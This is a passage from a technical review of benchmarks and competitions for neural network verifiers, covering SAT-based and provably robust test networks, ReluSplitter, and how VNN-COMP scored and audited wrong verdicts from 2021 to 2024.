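At (0.5, 0.5) every clause neuron is zero and y₁ reaches 1. Only y₂ shows that this point is not a truth assignment. The same happens in any formula whose clauses all have at least two literals, because two literals of value 0.5 add up to 1.

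An early version of this safeguard didn't work, as Manino and colleagues point out. The original complexity proof required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε, for some small ε, to keep each input near 0 or 1. But every x between 0 and 1 meets this condition. At x = 0.5, for example, both terms are zero. A benchmark built this way would have labelled the four-clause formula UNSAT even though (0.5, 0.5) was a valid counterexample, so a correct verifier would have looked faulty. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses a condition that works, ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5 = 0, which holds only at 0 and 1.

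With the corrected encoding, small numerical errors can't change the correct verdict on an unsatisfiable formula. Rounding each value of an input to the nearer of 0 and 1 moves the values by a total of y₂. At the rounded point some clause is false, so its neuron outputs 1. Moving back to the original input can lower that neuron's output by at most y₂, so the clause neurons total at least 1 − y₂ for every input. No input therefore comes close to satisfying both conditions.

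On a satisfiable formula, the counterexamples are isolated corners of the input box, which could make the SAT ReLU benchmark very sensitive to some bugs. One of the faults that Zhou and colleagues added to verifiers shrinks the input box by a fraction α, and SoundnessBench didn't detect it until α reached 0.26. With α = 0.01, a verifier running on SAT ReLU would check only inputs from 0.005 to 0.995, where the usual linear upper bound on ReLU(2x − 1) is x − 0.005. Each variable would then add at least 0.005 to y₂, so y₂ couldn't be zero, and the verifier would wrongly return UNSAT without splitting.

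This works only if the verifier hasn't already found a satisfying corner by other means, such as an initial attack. Manino's preliminary notes in *NeuroCodeBench*, the software that generates the instances, suggest that this may be a problem, since Marabou solved all the satisfiable instances instantly but timed out on unsatisfiable ones with more than two variables.

### Generating formulas with known answers

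To make a satisfiable formula, Manino and colleagues choose an assignment first and then add random clauses that it satisfies. To make an unsatisfiable one, they start with the contradictory clauses "x₁" and "not x₁". They then repeatedly pick a clause c and a variable x that is not in it, and replace c with "c or x" and "c or not x". Both new clauses are true exactly when c is true, so the formula stays unsatisfiable. Doing this once to each starting clause, with x₂ as the new variable, gives the four-clause example.

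The 2025 version has 96 formulas, each with 5 to 144 variables and up to six clauses per variable. The largest network has 864 neurons for clauses and 288 for y₂.

The method used to generate unsatisfiable formulas also guarantees that each has a short proof. A search that fixed variables to 0 or 1 by following the generator's splits would need only one case per clause, or 864 for the largest formula. A verifier isn't given those splits, so much of the difficulty is in choosing which variable to split next.

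The same group tested eight general-purpose software verifiers, which check C programs, on 912 programs with known verdicts. These include the SAT ReLU networks, single layers and activation functions. For programs with one input, they established some verdicts by trying every possible 32-bit number. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%. Because the correct verdicts were known, Manino and colleagues could count wrong answers directly instead of relying on disagreements between tools.

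### Networks with a built-in proof of robustness

Troxell and colleagues created VeriStress-GT, a set of nine methods, which they call constructors, for building provably robust networks. The correct verdict is therefore UNSAT. Each constructor has settings that make the instance harder without changing the verdict.

The simplest constructor, constant-on-box, makes the network ignore its input throughout the allowed region. Suppose an input x can vary only within a range [a, b]. The first layers compute

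t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b),

where t is a fixed number. Neither ReLU is ever active in the range, so the result is always t. Doing this for every input turns the whole box into a single point, and the rest of the network always gives the same output. If the correct class wins at that point, it wins everywhere in the box.

The rest of the network can be any size, but even plain interval bounds are exact here because both ReLUs stay at zero. Constant-on-box therefore mostly tests whether a verifier can process a large network. The experiment used up to 50 wide layers.

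The second constructor, mutually exclusive activation patterns (MEAP), targets verifiers that bound neurons separately. It uses pairs of neurons that can't both be inactive. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and a pair consists of ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(0.1 − x). The inputs to the two ReLUs always add up to 0.2, so the larger is at least 0.1. The correct class's score is the larger of the two outputs and every other class scores 0, so the correct class always scores highest.

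Interval bounds do not capture this connection. Each neuron outputs between 0 and 1.1, so the bounds allow both outputs to be zero at once, which would make the classes tie. Splitting the range at x = 0 rules out a tie, since on each half one of the neurons outputs at least 0.1.

The general version replaces x with a weighted sum of the input changes, w·(x − x₀). The values before each pair of ReLUs are γ + w·(x − x₀) and γ − w·(x − x₀), which add up to 2γ, so the larger output is at least γ. The correct class's score is the smallest of these larger outputs across all pairs, so it is also at least γ. If the weight vectors w point in different directions, a verifier may have to split separately for each pair, and the number of cases can double each time. The experiment used up to 128 pairs and values of γ as small as 0.00001.

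The paired-bias constructor applies a similar idea to convolutional networks. The two channels in each pair use the same filter but different biases, so they compute ReLU(s + b) and ReLU(s + c), where s is the filter's result and b is larger than c. ReLU never decreases, so the first output minus the second is never negative. The correct class's score is a positive constant Γ plus the average of these differences over all pairs and positions, and the other classes score 0. The correct class therefore wins by at least Γ on every input, whatever the earlier layers compute.

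Suppose s ranges from −1 to 1, b = 0.1, c = −0.1 and Γ = 0.1. The difference really lies between 0 and 0.2, but the verifier may compute much lower limits:

| Method | Lower limit on the difference | Lower limit on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0 | 0.1 |
| Separate linear bounds | −0.405 | −0.305 |
| Separate intervals | −0.9 | −0.8 |

If every pair looked like this one, the verifier would have to raise roughly three-quarters of the differences to zero before the average was high enough to prove the property.

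### How reliable are the other labels?

The remaining six constructors use different arguments:

- **Exact radius** uses mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method, to find the distance to the nearest counterexample. It then sets ε just below that distance.
- **Input-corner stress** makes the wrong classes' scores convex, so that their maximum must lie at a corner of the box. Checking the corners proves the property.
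- **Deep contractive CNN** uses layers that shrink the difference between any two inputs until it is too small to change the class.
- **Fixed-ordering attention** and **dominant-key attention** limit how much a small change to the input can affect an attention layer, the main component of a transformer.
- **Polynomial network** places the box close to the decision boundary of a network whose activation function raises numbers to a power.

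Two of these labels are less certain than the others. Troxell and colleagues tested the polynomial instances by searching the box for the decision boundary from 50 random starting points, and kept an instance if every search failed. This is good evidence but not a proof, for the same reason that a failed PGD attack is not a proof.

The exact-radius labels depend on an optimisation solver that works with rounded numbers, so a label could be wrong when ε is very close to the exact radius. They also depend on a method that some verifiers use. The two constructors that produce these labels supply 53 of the 225 instances in the experiment. The other labels follow from mathematical arguments that a reader can check.

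### Eight false alarms and one false proof

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on the 225 instances, with a limit of 600 seconds each. The table gives the number of properties each tool proved:

| Constructor | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-on-box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| MEAP | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Paired-bias CNN | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
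| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Input-corner stress | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Deep contractive CNN | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Dominant-key attention | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed-ordering attention | 17 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Polynomial network | 22 | 16 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the zeros mean that the tool could not process that kind of network. The paper gives nnenum's total as 102 proofs, three fewer than the sum of these figures. All the tools ran on CPUs, which put those designed for GPUs at a disadvantage.

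Verification was harder with higher polynomial degrees and with smaller gaps between the box and a known point on the decision boundary. With polynomial networks, α,β-CROWN proved all five instances at every degree up to 16, but only two of five at degree 22. When the gap shrank from 0.005 to 0.0001, the number of instances it proved fell from five out of five to one. The number of inputs and the width of the network made little difference.

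Marabou returned SAT on five instances, NeuralSAT on two and nnenum on one, although every instance was labeled UNSAT. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these answers to numerical tolerance. Several verifiers returned SAT when ε was 0.999 times the exact radius. At that ε, the nearest counterexample is just outside the box, and a verifier that tolerates small numerical errors may still accept it.

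A valid witness strictly inside the box would instead show that the label was wrong, but Troxell and colleagues don't report checking the witnesses for the eight answers.

They found the more serious bug in a separate test, where they set ε larger than the exact radius so that each network had a counterexample. A popular open-source verifier still returned UNSAT. They did not name the tool because the paper was under anonymous review.

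The verifier combined the results for different classes incorrectly. Suppose an image belongs to class 1 of three. A counterexample exists if class 2 or class 3 can win, so the verifier has to check both. In an early mixed-integer programming step, it kept only the last result, so it returned UNSAT if class 2 could win but class 3 could not. Troxell and colleagues proposed a fix, and the developers approved it.

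None of the 225 robust instances could have exposed this bug. On a robust network no other class can win, so the last result is always "no" and UNSAT is the correct answer. SoundnessBench's convolutional and fully connected networks would not have exposed it either, because they have only two classes and the verifier has only one result to keep.

### Rewriting a network without changing its function

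Li and Nguyen presented ReluSplitter in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, at a software engineering conference in November 2025. The tool takes an existing instance and replaces stable neurons with unstable ones, which a verifier may have to split. A neuron is stable if its ReLU is always active or always inactive in the allowed region.

The method relies on an identity that holds for any numbers z and τ:

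z = ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z) + τ.

If z is larger than τ, the first ReLU gives z − τ and the second gives zero. If z is smaller, the first gives zero and the second gives τ − z. If z equals τ, both give zero. In all three cases, τ plus the first output minus the second equals z.

ReluSplitter applies this to the value z that a neuron computes before its ReLU. Two new neurons compute the two terms, and a third neuron in an extra layer combines them and applies the original ReLU. If z ranges from l to u and τ lies between them, both new neurons are unstable. The tool can also multiply the inputs of the two new neurons by different constants, one positive and one negative, and divide their outputs by the same constants.

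In Li and Nguyen's example, a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), with x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The value before the ReLU ranges from 3 to 7, so the neuron is always active. With τ = 4.5, ReluSplitter replaces it with

- n₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5)
- n₂ = ReLU(3.5 − x₁ − x₂)
- n₃ = ReLU(n₁ − n₂ + 4.5).

At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the original neuron outputs 3, and the new neurons give n₁ = 0, n₂ = 1.5 and n₃ = 3. Interval bounds on n₃ are still 3 to 7, so a simple interval method loses no precision in this step. A linear method does, because it could treat the original neuron as exactly x₁ + x₂ + 1 but now has to approximate two unstable ReLUs.

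The rewritten network is also larger, which could slow a verifier down by itself. To separate the two effects, Li and Nguyen built a second version of each network with the same number of extra neurons but no added instability. They used only instances that the verifiers could originally solve within one or two minutes, and tripled the time limit for the new versions. The table gives the results for 41 instances on MNIST digit classifiers, with running times as multiples of the original:

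| Verifier | ReluSplitter, mean | ReluSplitter, median | ReluSplitter, largest | Same size but stable, mean | ReluSplitter timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 12.6 | 1.1 | 149.8 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Marabou | 6.6 | 1.7 | 20.0 | 0.8 | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 6.4 | 1.3 | 66.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| nnenum | 7.5 | 4.7 | 54.7 | 1.6 | 1 |

Most of the slowdown comes from the added instability rather than the added size. The medians are much lower than the means because many instances were so easy that loading the software took most of the time. On convolutional and residual networks, 55 of the rewritten instances timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. Only seven of these could be solved with a 20-minute limit.

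Li and Nguyen found no verifier that returned SAT on one version and UNSAT on another, so the experiment revealed no soundness bugs. However, nnenum sometimes crashed on the rewritten networks, although it handled the other two versions. The other verifiers handled all three.

### Which errors each kind of instance can expose

The correct verdict is UNSAT for all 225 VeriStress-GT instances, so a program that ignored its input and always returned UNSAT would get a perfect score. Robust networks can expose a verifier's false alarms and its failures to prove true properties, but not its false proofs.

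| Instance | Correct answer | Errors it can expose | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | UNSAT | Wrong SAT, failure to prove a true property | Wrong UNSAT |
| Network with a known counterexample | SAT | Wrong UNSAT, invalid witness | False alarms on true properties |
| Two equivalent networks | The same on both | Contradictory answers | The same wrong answer on both |

SAT ReLU contains both true and false properties, so a verifier can't score well by always giving the same answer. The exact-radius constructor can also produce both, by setting ε just below or just above the radius.

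Input-corner stress could be adapted in the same way. It sets the threshold for each wrong class slightly above that class's highest score at any corner. Setting one class's threshold slightly below its highest score instead would make the property false, and the tester would know which corner was the counterexample. An attack might find that corner, but it could get stuck at another.

A tester can check a verifier against itself by running it on two equivalent networks, which helps when no other tool can finish. The comparison is uninformative if the same bug affects both runs or if either run times out.

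ReluSplitter also makes proofs harder without making counterexamples harder to find. The rewritten network computes the same function as the original, so apart from rounding, a PGD attack takes the same steps on both. If the attack finds a counterexample on the original, it will find one on the rewritten network too, before the verifier runs any proof code. Applying ReluSplitter to SoundnessBench would avoid this problem, since the benchmark's counterexamples are already hard to find, but the harder proofs would cause even more timeouts.

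### Whether artificial networks test the same code as real ones

A bug exposed by an artificial network is still a real bug in the verifier. For example, the tool that kept only the last class's result could have made the same mistake on a medical image classifier. A test that finds no bugs is harder to interpret, because an artificial network may exercise only a small part of the verifier's code.

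SAT ReLU networks have one fully connected hidden layer, and nearly all their weights are small whole numbers. They can test how a verifier splits cases and combines two output conditions, but not how it handles convolutions, attention or smooth activation functions, so they would not have revealed Marabou's failures on tanh networks and vision transformers. They are also unlikely to reveal rounding errors, since computers can add small whole numbers exactly.

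A network's size can also affect which of the verifier's code runs. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN's developers write that the tool also uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. A small artificial network may therefore test code that never runs on a large image classifier, and miss the code that does.

VeriStress-GT covers more kinds of layers, but its networks have an unusually regular structure. α,β-CROWN proved 86% of its instances, compared with 46% (41 of 90) on a standard set of MNIST classifiers, where the time limit was 360 seconds. Troxell and colleagues have not yet covered residual networks.

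Adding more layer types would not be enough to catch a bug like the one in auto_LiRPA. The proof for the paired-bias constructor holds whatever layers come first, so a tester could put an average pooling layer there. A verifier that used the wrong stride would compute wrong bounds for that layer, but if it finished, it would still return the correct verdict, UNSAT.

ReluSplitter stays closest to real networks because it keeps the original's layers and weights except where it splits them. But it can split only fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU, so it tests a verifier's code for other layer types no differently than the original network does.

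Testing one layer at a time is another way to reach specific code. Manino and colleagues' C programs include 86 properties of single layers, half of them false, and 14 of the 86 concern average pooling. A similar test for neural network verifiers, with a false property and overlapping pooling windows, could expose the stride error in a network with only a few inputs, as long as the tester turned off the initial attack.

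## Wrong answers in the competition from 2021 to 2024

VNN-COMP's queries concern networks for tasks such as collision avoidance, image recognition and database indexing. Most of these queries have no known answer, unlike queries about networks built by formula, so the organisers have to decide which tool is wrong when two disagree. They changed how they decide this after 2021, which also changed what counted as a wrong answer.

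### How the points work

The first competition, in 2020, had no winner, and each team ran its own tool on its own hardware. Scoring began in 2021, when Bak and colleagues ran every tool on rented machines of roughly equal cost. A correct UNSAT earned 10 points. A correct SAT also earned 10, or only 1 if random tests or a simple attack could also find a counterexample. A tool lost 100 points for a wrong answer and none for a timeout. The fastest tool on each instance got 2 extra points and the second fastest got 1.

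The organisers group related instances into benchmarks. A tool's score on each benchmark is its points as a percentage of the best tool's points. Its total is the sum of these scores, so a benchmark with 20 instances counts as much as one with 200.

The table shows the results of four of the tools on a 2021 benchmark of 60 robustness queries about digit classifiers with pooling layers. The number of wrong answers can be calculated from the points.

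| Tool | Correct UNSAT | Correct SAT | Judged wrong | Points | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 53 | 7 | 0 | 704 | 100.0 |
| VeriNet | 51 | 7 | 0 | 580 | 82.4 |
| NNV | 53 | 0 | 7 | −168 | 0 |
| Marabou | 27 | 7 | 26 | −2,260 | 0 |

A negative result counts as zero, so a tool's losses on one benchmark can't reduce its score on another. Without the penalties, Marabou would have had 340 points here and a benchmark score of 48.3. The 26 wrong answers lowered its total, which was 339.0, by 48.3 points and did not change its ranking. Four wrong answers would have lowered the total by the same amount.

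In 2022 the organisers began to give 10 points for every correct SAT, and in 2023 they dropped the speed bonus and raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 100 points to 150. One wrong answer now cancels 15 correct ones instead of 10, which matters most on small benchmarks. On a 2023 benchmark that did not count towards the ranking, for example, α,β-CROWN proved 14 properties of VGGNet16, a large image classifier, and had one result judged wrong. It ended with −10 points and a score of zero. With the old penalty it would have had 40 points and a score of 33.3.

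### 2021: deciding by comparison

In 2021 a tool could answer SAT without supplying a counterexample, so the organisers often had nothing to check. Bak and colleagues considered two ways to settle disagreements. Under majority voting, the more common answer counts as correct. Under "odd one out", an answer counts as wrong only if a single tool gives it and all the others disagree. If two or more tools share the minority answer, or only two tools finish and they disagree, no tool gains or loses points on that instance.

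Like DeepGalaxy's comparison, both rules can penalise the only correct tool. Suppose verifiers A and B both omit the branch x ≥ 0 of the one-input network y = ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x) and return UNSAT for the false property y ≤ 0.8, while C correctly returns SAT. Under either rule, C loses 100 points, and A and B gain 10 each for their wrong answer.

The two rules give different results when B times out, or when two more verifiers, D and E, join in:

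| Answers for y ≤ 0.8 | Majority voting | Odd one out | Who is really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: UNSAT. C: SAT | Penalises C | Penalises C | A and B |
| A: UNSAT. B: timeout. C: SAT | Tie | Ignores the instance | A |
| A, B and D: UNSAT. C and E: SAT | Penalises C and E | Ignores the instance | A, B and D |

The odd-one-out rule is less likely to penalize a correct tool, but it also leaves more wrong answers unpenalized. In their review of the first three competitions, Brix and colleagues describe the 2021 rule as a majority vote, but the benchmark scores that Bak and colleagues published use the odd-one-out rule.

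The choice mattered for third place. Bak and colleagues also subtracted each tool's start-up time in two ways. Under one method, the verifier OVAL had 582.0 points and ERAN had 581.1. On the benchmark that the OVAL team had proposed, the best tool had 164 points, so a single correct answer added 6.1 points to the total and a single penalty removed up to 61. The order of the two tools could therefore depend on how the organisers judged a few disputed instances. Under the other method, ERAN led by more than 60 points. The organisers gave both tools third place.

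Bak and colleagues acknowledged that, under either rule, the tool with the mismatched answer might have been correct. They proposed a standard format for counterexamples. Elsaleh and Katz later used queries from this competition to test DelBugV.

### 2022: the burden of proof

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule that replaced these comparisons. When tools disagree, the one that returned SAT has to supply a counterexample, and its answer is correct if and only if the counterexample is valid.

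In the example, C would now submit x = 1. The organisers would run the network, get y = 1 and penalise both A and B, even if ten other tools had also returned UNSAT. But if C submitted the invalid witness x = 0.7, C would lose 100 points, and A and B would each earn 10 for their false proofs.

The new rule revealed wrong answers from a tool called CGDTest. Müller and colleagues report that it often returned UNSAT on properties for which other tools found counterexamples, and they count 41 bad results in all. Its developers describe it as a testing algorithm that starts from a random input and uses gradient descent to look for one that meets the given constraints. They mention no method for proving that such an input doesn't exist.

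CGDTest nevertheless received credit for 304 UNSAT answers and finished fifth out of 11, ahead of PeregriNN and Marabou, which have proof methods. If it returned UNSAT whenever it found no counterexample, as the results suggest, none of those 304 answers was a proof. Many of the properties may still have been true, but the organisers could not tell a correct guess from a proof.

The rule can also penalise a correct verdict. In 2022, α,β-CROWN returned SAT on an instance where the property was false, but the competition version did not save the counterexample, so the tool lost 100 points. Its developers fixed the problem in a later version.

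### Four years of recorded errors

The next two reports are *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) and *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). From 2022 on, the reports count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together. A dash means the tool did not compete that year.

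| Tool | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 26 | 1 | 0 | 403 |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | 35 | 281 |
| CORA | – | – | – | 101 |
| NNV | 12 | – | 35 | 0 |
| CGDTest | – | 41 | – | – |
| Debona | 14 | 0 | – | – |
| VeraPak | – | 5 | – | – |
| NeuralVerification.jl | 5 | – | – | – |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Venus | 1 | – | – | – |
| Total | 58 | 48 | 71 | 787 |

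These numbers don't reliably show which tools have soundness bugs, because very different errors receive the same penalty. Suppose three tools check y ≤ 0.8, and a fourth supplies a valid counterexample. The first returns UNSAT, the second returns SAT with the invalid witness x = 0.7, and the third finds x = 1 but writes it to the file incorrectly, so the organisers can't read it. Under the 2023 rules, each of these three tools loses 150 points.

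Only the first tool has made a false claim of safety, which could lead someone to deploy a network that fails. The second tool has the right verdict, but its witness does not support that verdict, so the tool may have a bug in its search or in how it runs the network. The third tool has done the hard part correctly and needs only a change to the code that writes the file.

The benchmark tables are often detailed enough to tell some of these errors apart. In the 2021 pooling benchmark, for example, α,β-CROWN settled all 60 instances, finding 53 properties true and seven false. NNV received credit for 53 UNSAT answers, so its seven penalties were for returning UNSAT on the false properties. Marabou found counterexamples for all seven false properties, so its 26 penalties were for returning SAT on true ones.

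If α,β-CROWN's 60 verdicts were right, Marabou's 26 errors were false alarms and NNV's seven were false proofs. Marabou lost almost four times as many points, although NNV's errors were more dangerous. Several other tools agreed with most of those 60 verdicts, but without witness files nobody could check whether any of Marabou's 26 alarms was real.

From 2022 on, the organisers could reject an UNSAT answer only if some tool had supplied a valid counterexample. If no tool found one anywhere in a benchmark, every penalty on that benchmark must have been for a SAT answer with a missing or invalid witness.

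### Marabou's perfect score on vision transformers

The table omits the most serious known error of 2023. One benchmark that year had 200 robustness queries about two small vision transformers. Marabou returned UNSAT on all 200 and scored 100. α,β-CROWN, the only other tool with results, proved 79 properties and scored 39.5.

After the competition, α,β-CROWN's team found that Marabou's method was unsound on these networks. Marabou first computes bounds on the neurons. It then describes a possible counterexample as a set of constraints and uses Gurobi to check whether any values satisfy them. If Gurobi reports that the constraints are infeasible, Marabou returns UNSAT. But Gurobi could report this even when counterexamples should exist.

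A ReLU network becomes linear once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. A vision transformer stays nonlinear because it also multiplies computed values by one another and uses softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These operations give the solver harder, nonlinear constraints. Marabou's developers were still looking for a fix when the report came out, and SoundnessBench later reported that the same version gave false proofs on other transformers.

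The benchmark made the error hard to notice. α,β-CROWN's team had built it from CIFAR-10 images and removed every query for which an attack found a counterexample or which a basic bound method could easily prove. The filtering left queries that were difficult to prove but removed most of those that could expose a false proof. Neither tool found a counterexample on any of the 200 instances, so the organisers had no grounds to reject Marabou's answers. In the 2024 report, the same team warns that, for this reason, the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems.

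Brix and colleagues added a note about the error to the 2023 results but kept the scores. Marabou finished second with 594.1 points, ahead of PyRAT with 585.5 and NeuralSAT with 547.0. Without the 100 points from this benchmark, Marabou would have had 494.1 and finished fourth. α,β-CROWN would have had the best valid result on the benchmark, raising its total from 930.9 to 991.4.

### NNV's 41 penalties on YOLO

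The largest loss on any benchmark in 2023 was NNV's score of −6,150 on YOLO, a benchmark named after a family of object-detection networks. NNV received 41 penalties there and earned no points. The loss probably had nothing to do with false proofs. α,β-CROWN proved 63 properties on the same benchmark, and PyRAT proved 41.

No tool received credit for a counterexample on this benchmark. Under the burden of proof, the organisers could not have rejected an UNSAT answer from NNV, so all 41 penalties must have been for SAT answers without a valid witness. NNV's developers hadn't listed YOLO among the benchmarks they were entering. That year they used the same approach for every benchmark, first running the network on a fixed number of inputs to look for a counterexample. The mistake could be in how NNV read these networks, how it ran them or how it wrote the witness.

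The −6,150 points had no effect on the ranking because YOLO did not count towards the total in 2023. NNV's count of 35 in the table excludes the 41 penalties because it covers only scored benchmarks. Eight of those 35 came from nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for databases and other computer systems. No other tool found a counterexample there either, so these eight were also bad SAT answers.

The other 27 penalties, all given to NNV, are harder to interpret. They came from a benchmark of networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. Several tools found 27 counterexamples on this benchmark, while NNV was credited with none. NNV may have returned UNSAT on every false property, which would be a serious soundness bug, or it may have found all 27 counterexamples and made the same mistake each time it recorded one.

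Some of the published results contradict each other. On two further nn4sys instances, NNV earned points for a counterexample while PyRAT, NeuralSAT and nnenum earned points for proving the same property. If NNV's counterexamples were valid, the other three tools should have lost 150 points each. The contradiction may have arisen because the counterexamples violated the property only within the numerical tolerance.

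The explanation for NeuralSAT's 35 penalties also conflicts with the detailed results. A footnote attributes them all to constraints that NeuralSAT misread on nn4sys, but the benchmark tables show no penalties there and 35 on a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 42 of the 45 properties in that benchmark, so at least 32 of NeuralSAT's penalties were for answers on false properties. A misread constraint could have led to either a false proof or an invalid witness.

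### Ignoring the outputs that tools reported

In 2023, a counterexample file was supposed to contain an input and the network's output for it. Some tools left out the output, and others reported one that differed from the result in onnxruntime, the standard software the organisers used to run the networks. The rules were unclear about what should happen in these cases.

Brix and colleagues discarded all the reported outputs and computed their own. Suppose a tool submits x = 1 as a counterexample to y ≤ 0.8 and reports y = 1.3. The organisers run the network and get y = 1. The reported output is wrong, but 1 is still greater than 0.8, so they accept the counterexample.

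They also published the ranking that would have resulted from penalising every missing or incorrect output:

| Tool | Official score | Official place | Score with output penalties | Place with output penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 930.9 | 1 | 830.9 | 1 |
| Marabou | 594.1 | 2 | 531.6 | 2 |
| PyRAT | 585.5 | 3 | 276.6 | 5 |
| NeuralSAT | 547.0 | 4 | 469.6 | 3 |
| nnenum | 441.9 | 5 | 441.9 | 4 |
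| NNV | 176.4 | 6 | 176.4 | 6 |
| FastBATLLNN | 100.0 | 7 | 100.0 | 7 |

PyRAT would have lost more than half its points and dropped from third place to fifth. α,β-CROWN would have lost exactly 100 points, the maximum score on one benchmark.

The organisers' decision was sensible for judging verdicts, because the input alone is enough to show that a property is false. But if a tool computes y = 1.3 where the network gives 1, it may have misread the network, and its proofs could then be about the wrong network too. A missing output isn't evidence of misreading, and a very small difference may be due to rounding. The alternative ranking penalises missing and incorrect outputs equally, so it doesn't show which tools may have misread the network.

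### NeuralSAT and CORA in 2024

The 2024 competition kept the 150-point penalty and the practice of recomputing outputs. The number of bad results rose from 71 to 787. Eight teams took part, up from seven the year before. Every benchmark counted towards one of two rankings, so tools could no longer receive penalties on unscored benchmarks.

NeuralSAT had 281 bad results and finished last. Its results on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance benchmark, suggest that many of these came from the form of its counterexamples and not from false proofs. The competition used the same 186 instances in both years:

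| Year | Correct UNSAT | Correct SAT | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 138 | 46 | 0 | 1,840 |
| 2024 | 138 | 0 | 46 | −5,520 |

The number of proofs stayed the same, but 46 penalties replaced the 46 accepted counterexamples. The simplest explanation is that NeuralSAT still found the counterexamples but wrote them in a format that the scoring program couldn't use. A soundness bug could also produce these numbers, but only if NeuralSAT had stopped finding any of the counterexamples and returned UNSAT on nearly all of those instances. If the organisers had accepted the 46 answers, NeuralSAT would have scored 98.9 on this benchmark instead of zero.

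CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, finished second to last with 101 bad results. On ACAS Xu it proved 134 properties, found seven valid counterexamples and received 36 penalties, for a total of −3,990 points. At least 31 of the penalties must have been on false properties, because CORA had proved all but five of the true ones. A formatting error is plausible here too, but it can't have affected every counterexample file, since seven passed the check. CORA had not competed before, so there is no earlier result to compare with.

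ACAS Xu accounts for only 46 of NeuralSAT's 281 bad results and 36 of CORA's 101. The pattern on ACAS Xu doesn't show what went wrong on the other benchmarks, where some of the bad results could be false proofs.

Marabou had 403 bad results, more than NeuralSAT and CORA combined, but still finished third. Only one of the 403 was on ACAS Xu, where Marabou scored 88.2. A benchmark score can't go below zero, so how the bad results were spread across benchmarks mattered more than how many there were. A tool with 300 bad results on one large benchmark loses only the score it would have earned there, while a tool with a few on every small benchmark can lose almost all of its score.

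## How a competition should penalise and audit wrong answers

Marabou finished third in 2024 with 403 bad results, so a 150-point penalty is evidently a weaker deterrent than it looks. Its effect depends on how often wrong answers are detected and on how the scoring handles a negative total.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a tool has failed to prove a property. It can return "unknown", which earns nothing, or guess UNSAT. Let q be the probability that the guess is wrong, and d the probability that somebody exposes a wrong guess with a valid counterexample. The guess costs 150 points with probability qd and earns 10 otherwise, so on average it earns

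10(1 − qd) − 150qd = 10 − 160qd.

Guessing therefore scores higher on average than answering "unknown" whenever qd is below 1/16. Under the earlier penalty of 100 points, a guess averaged 10 − 110qd points, so the threshold was 1/11.

If a verifier's guesses are no better than a coin flip (q = 0.5), a hundred of them include about 50 false proofs. If one wrong answer in ten is detected, five of these lose 150 points each. The other 95 answers earn 10 points each, so the total is 200 points, or 2 per guess.

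The table gives the average for the same coin flip at other values of d, and adds a penalty ten times as large:

| Chance of exposure, d | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 150 | Penalty of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.45 | 9.2 | 2.45 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 2 | −65.5 |
| 0.5 | −17.5 | −30 | −367.5 |
| 1 | −45 | −70 | −745 |

When d is 0.01, guessing still gains points on average even under the largest penalty, and when d is zero, no penalty has any effect. A very large penalty also hurts honest teams. At 1,500 points, one accidental error would cancel 150 correct answers, which is more than most of the 2026 benchmarks contain.

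Well-hidden counterexamples make d very small. α,β-CROWN found at most ten of the 206 planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench. Suppose its only competitor answered UNSAT on all 206 instances. That program would be wrong every time, but it would gain 10 points on 196 instances and lose 150 on ten, finishing with 460 points. If the organisers scored it against the known answers instead, it would lose 30,900 points.

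### Losses stop at zero

A tool that would otherwise score few points on a benchmark has little to lose by guessing, because a negative total counts as zero. Suppose a tool can't prove anything on a 20-instance benchmark and guesses UNSAT on every instance. Let qd be 0.1 for each guess, independently of the others, which is above the threshold of 1/16. The guesses then lose 120 points on average before negative totals are counted as zero.

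But the tool has a 12% chance of receiving no penalties, which leaves it with 200 points, and a 27% chance of receiving exactly one, which leaves it with 40. Otherwise its total is negative and counts as zero, so it gains about 35 points on average.

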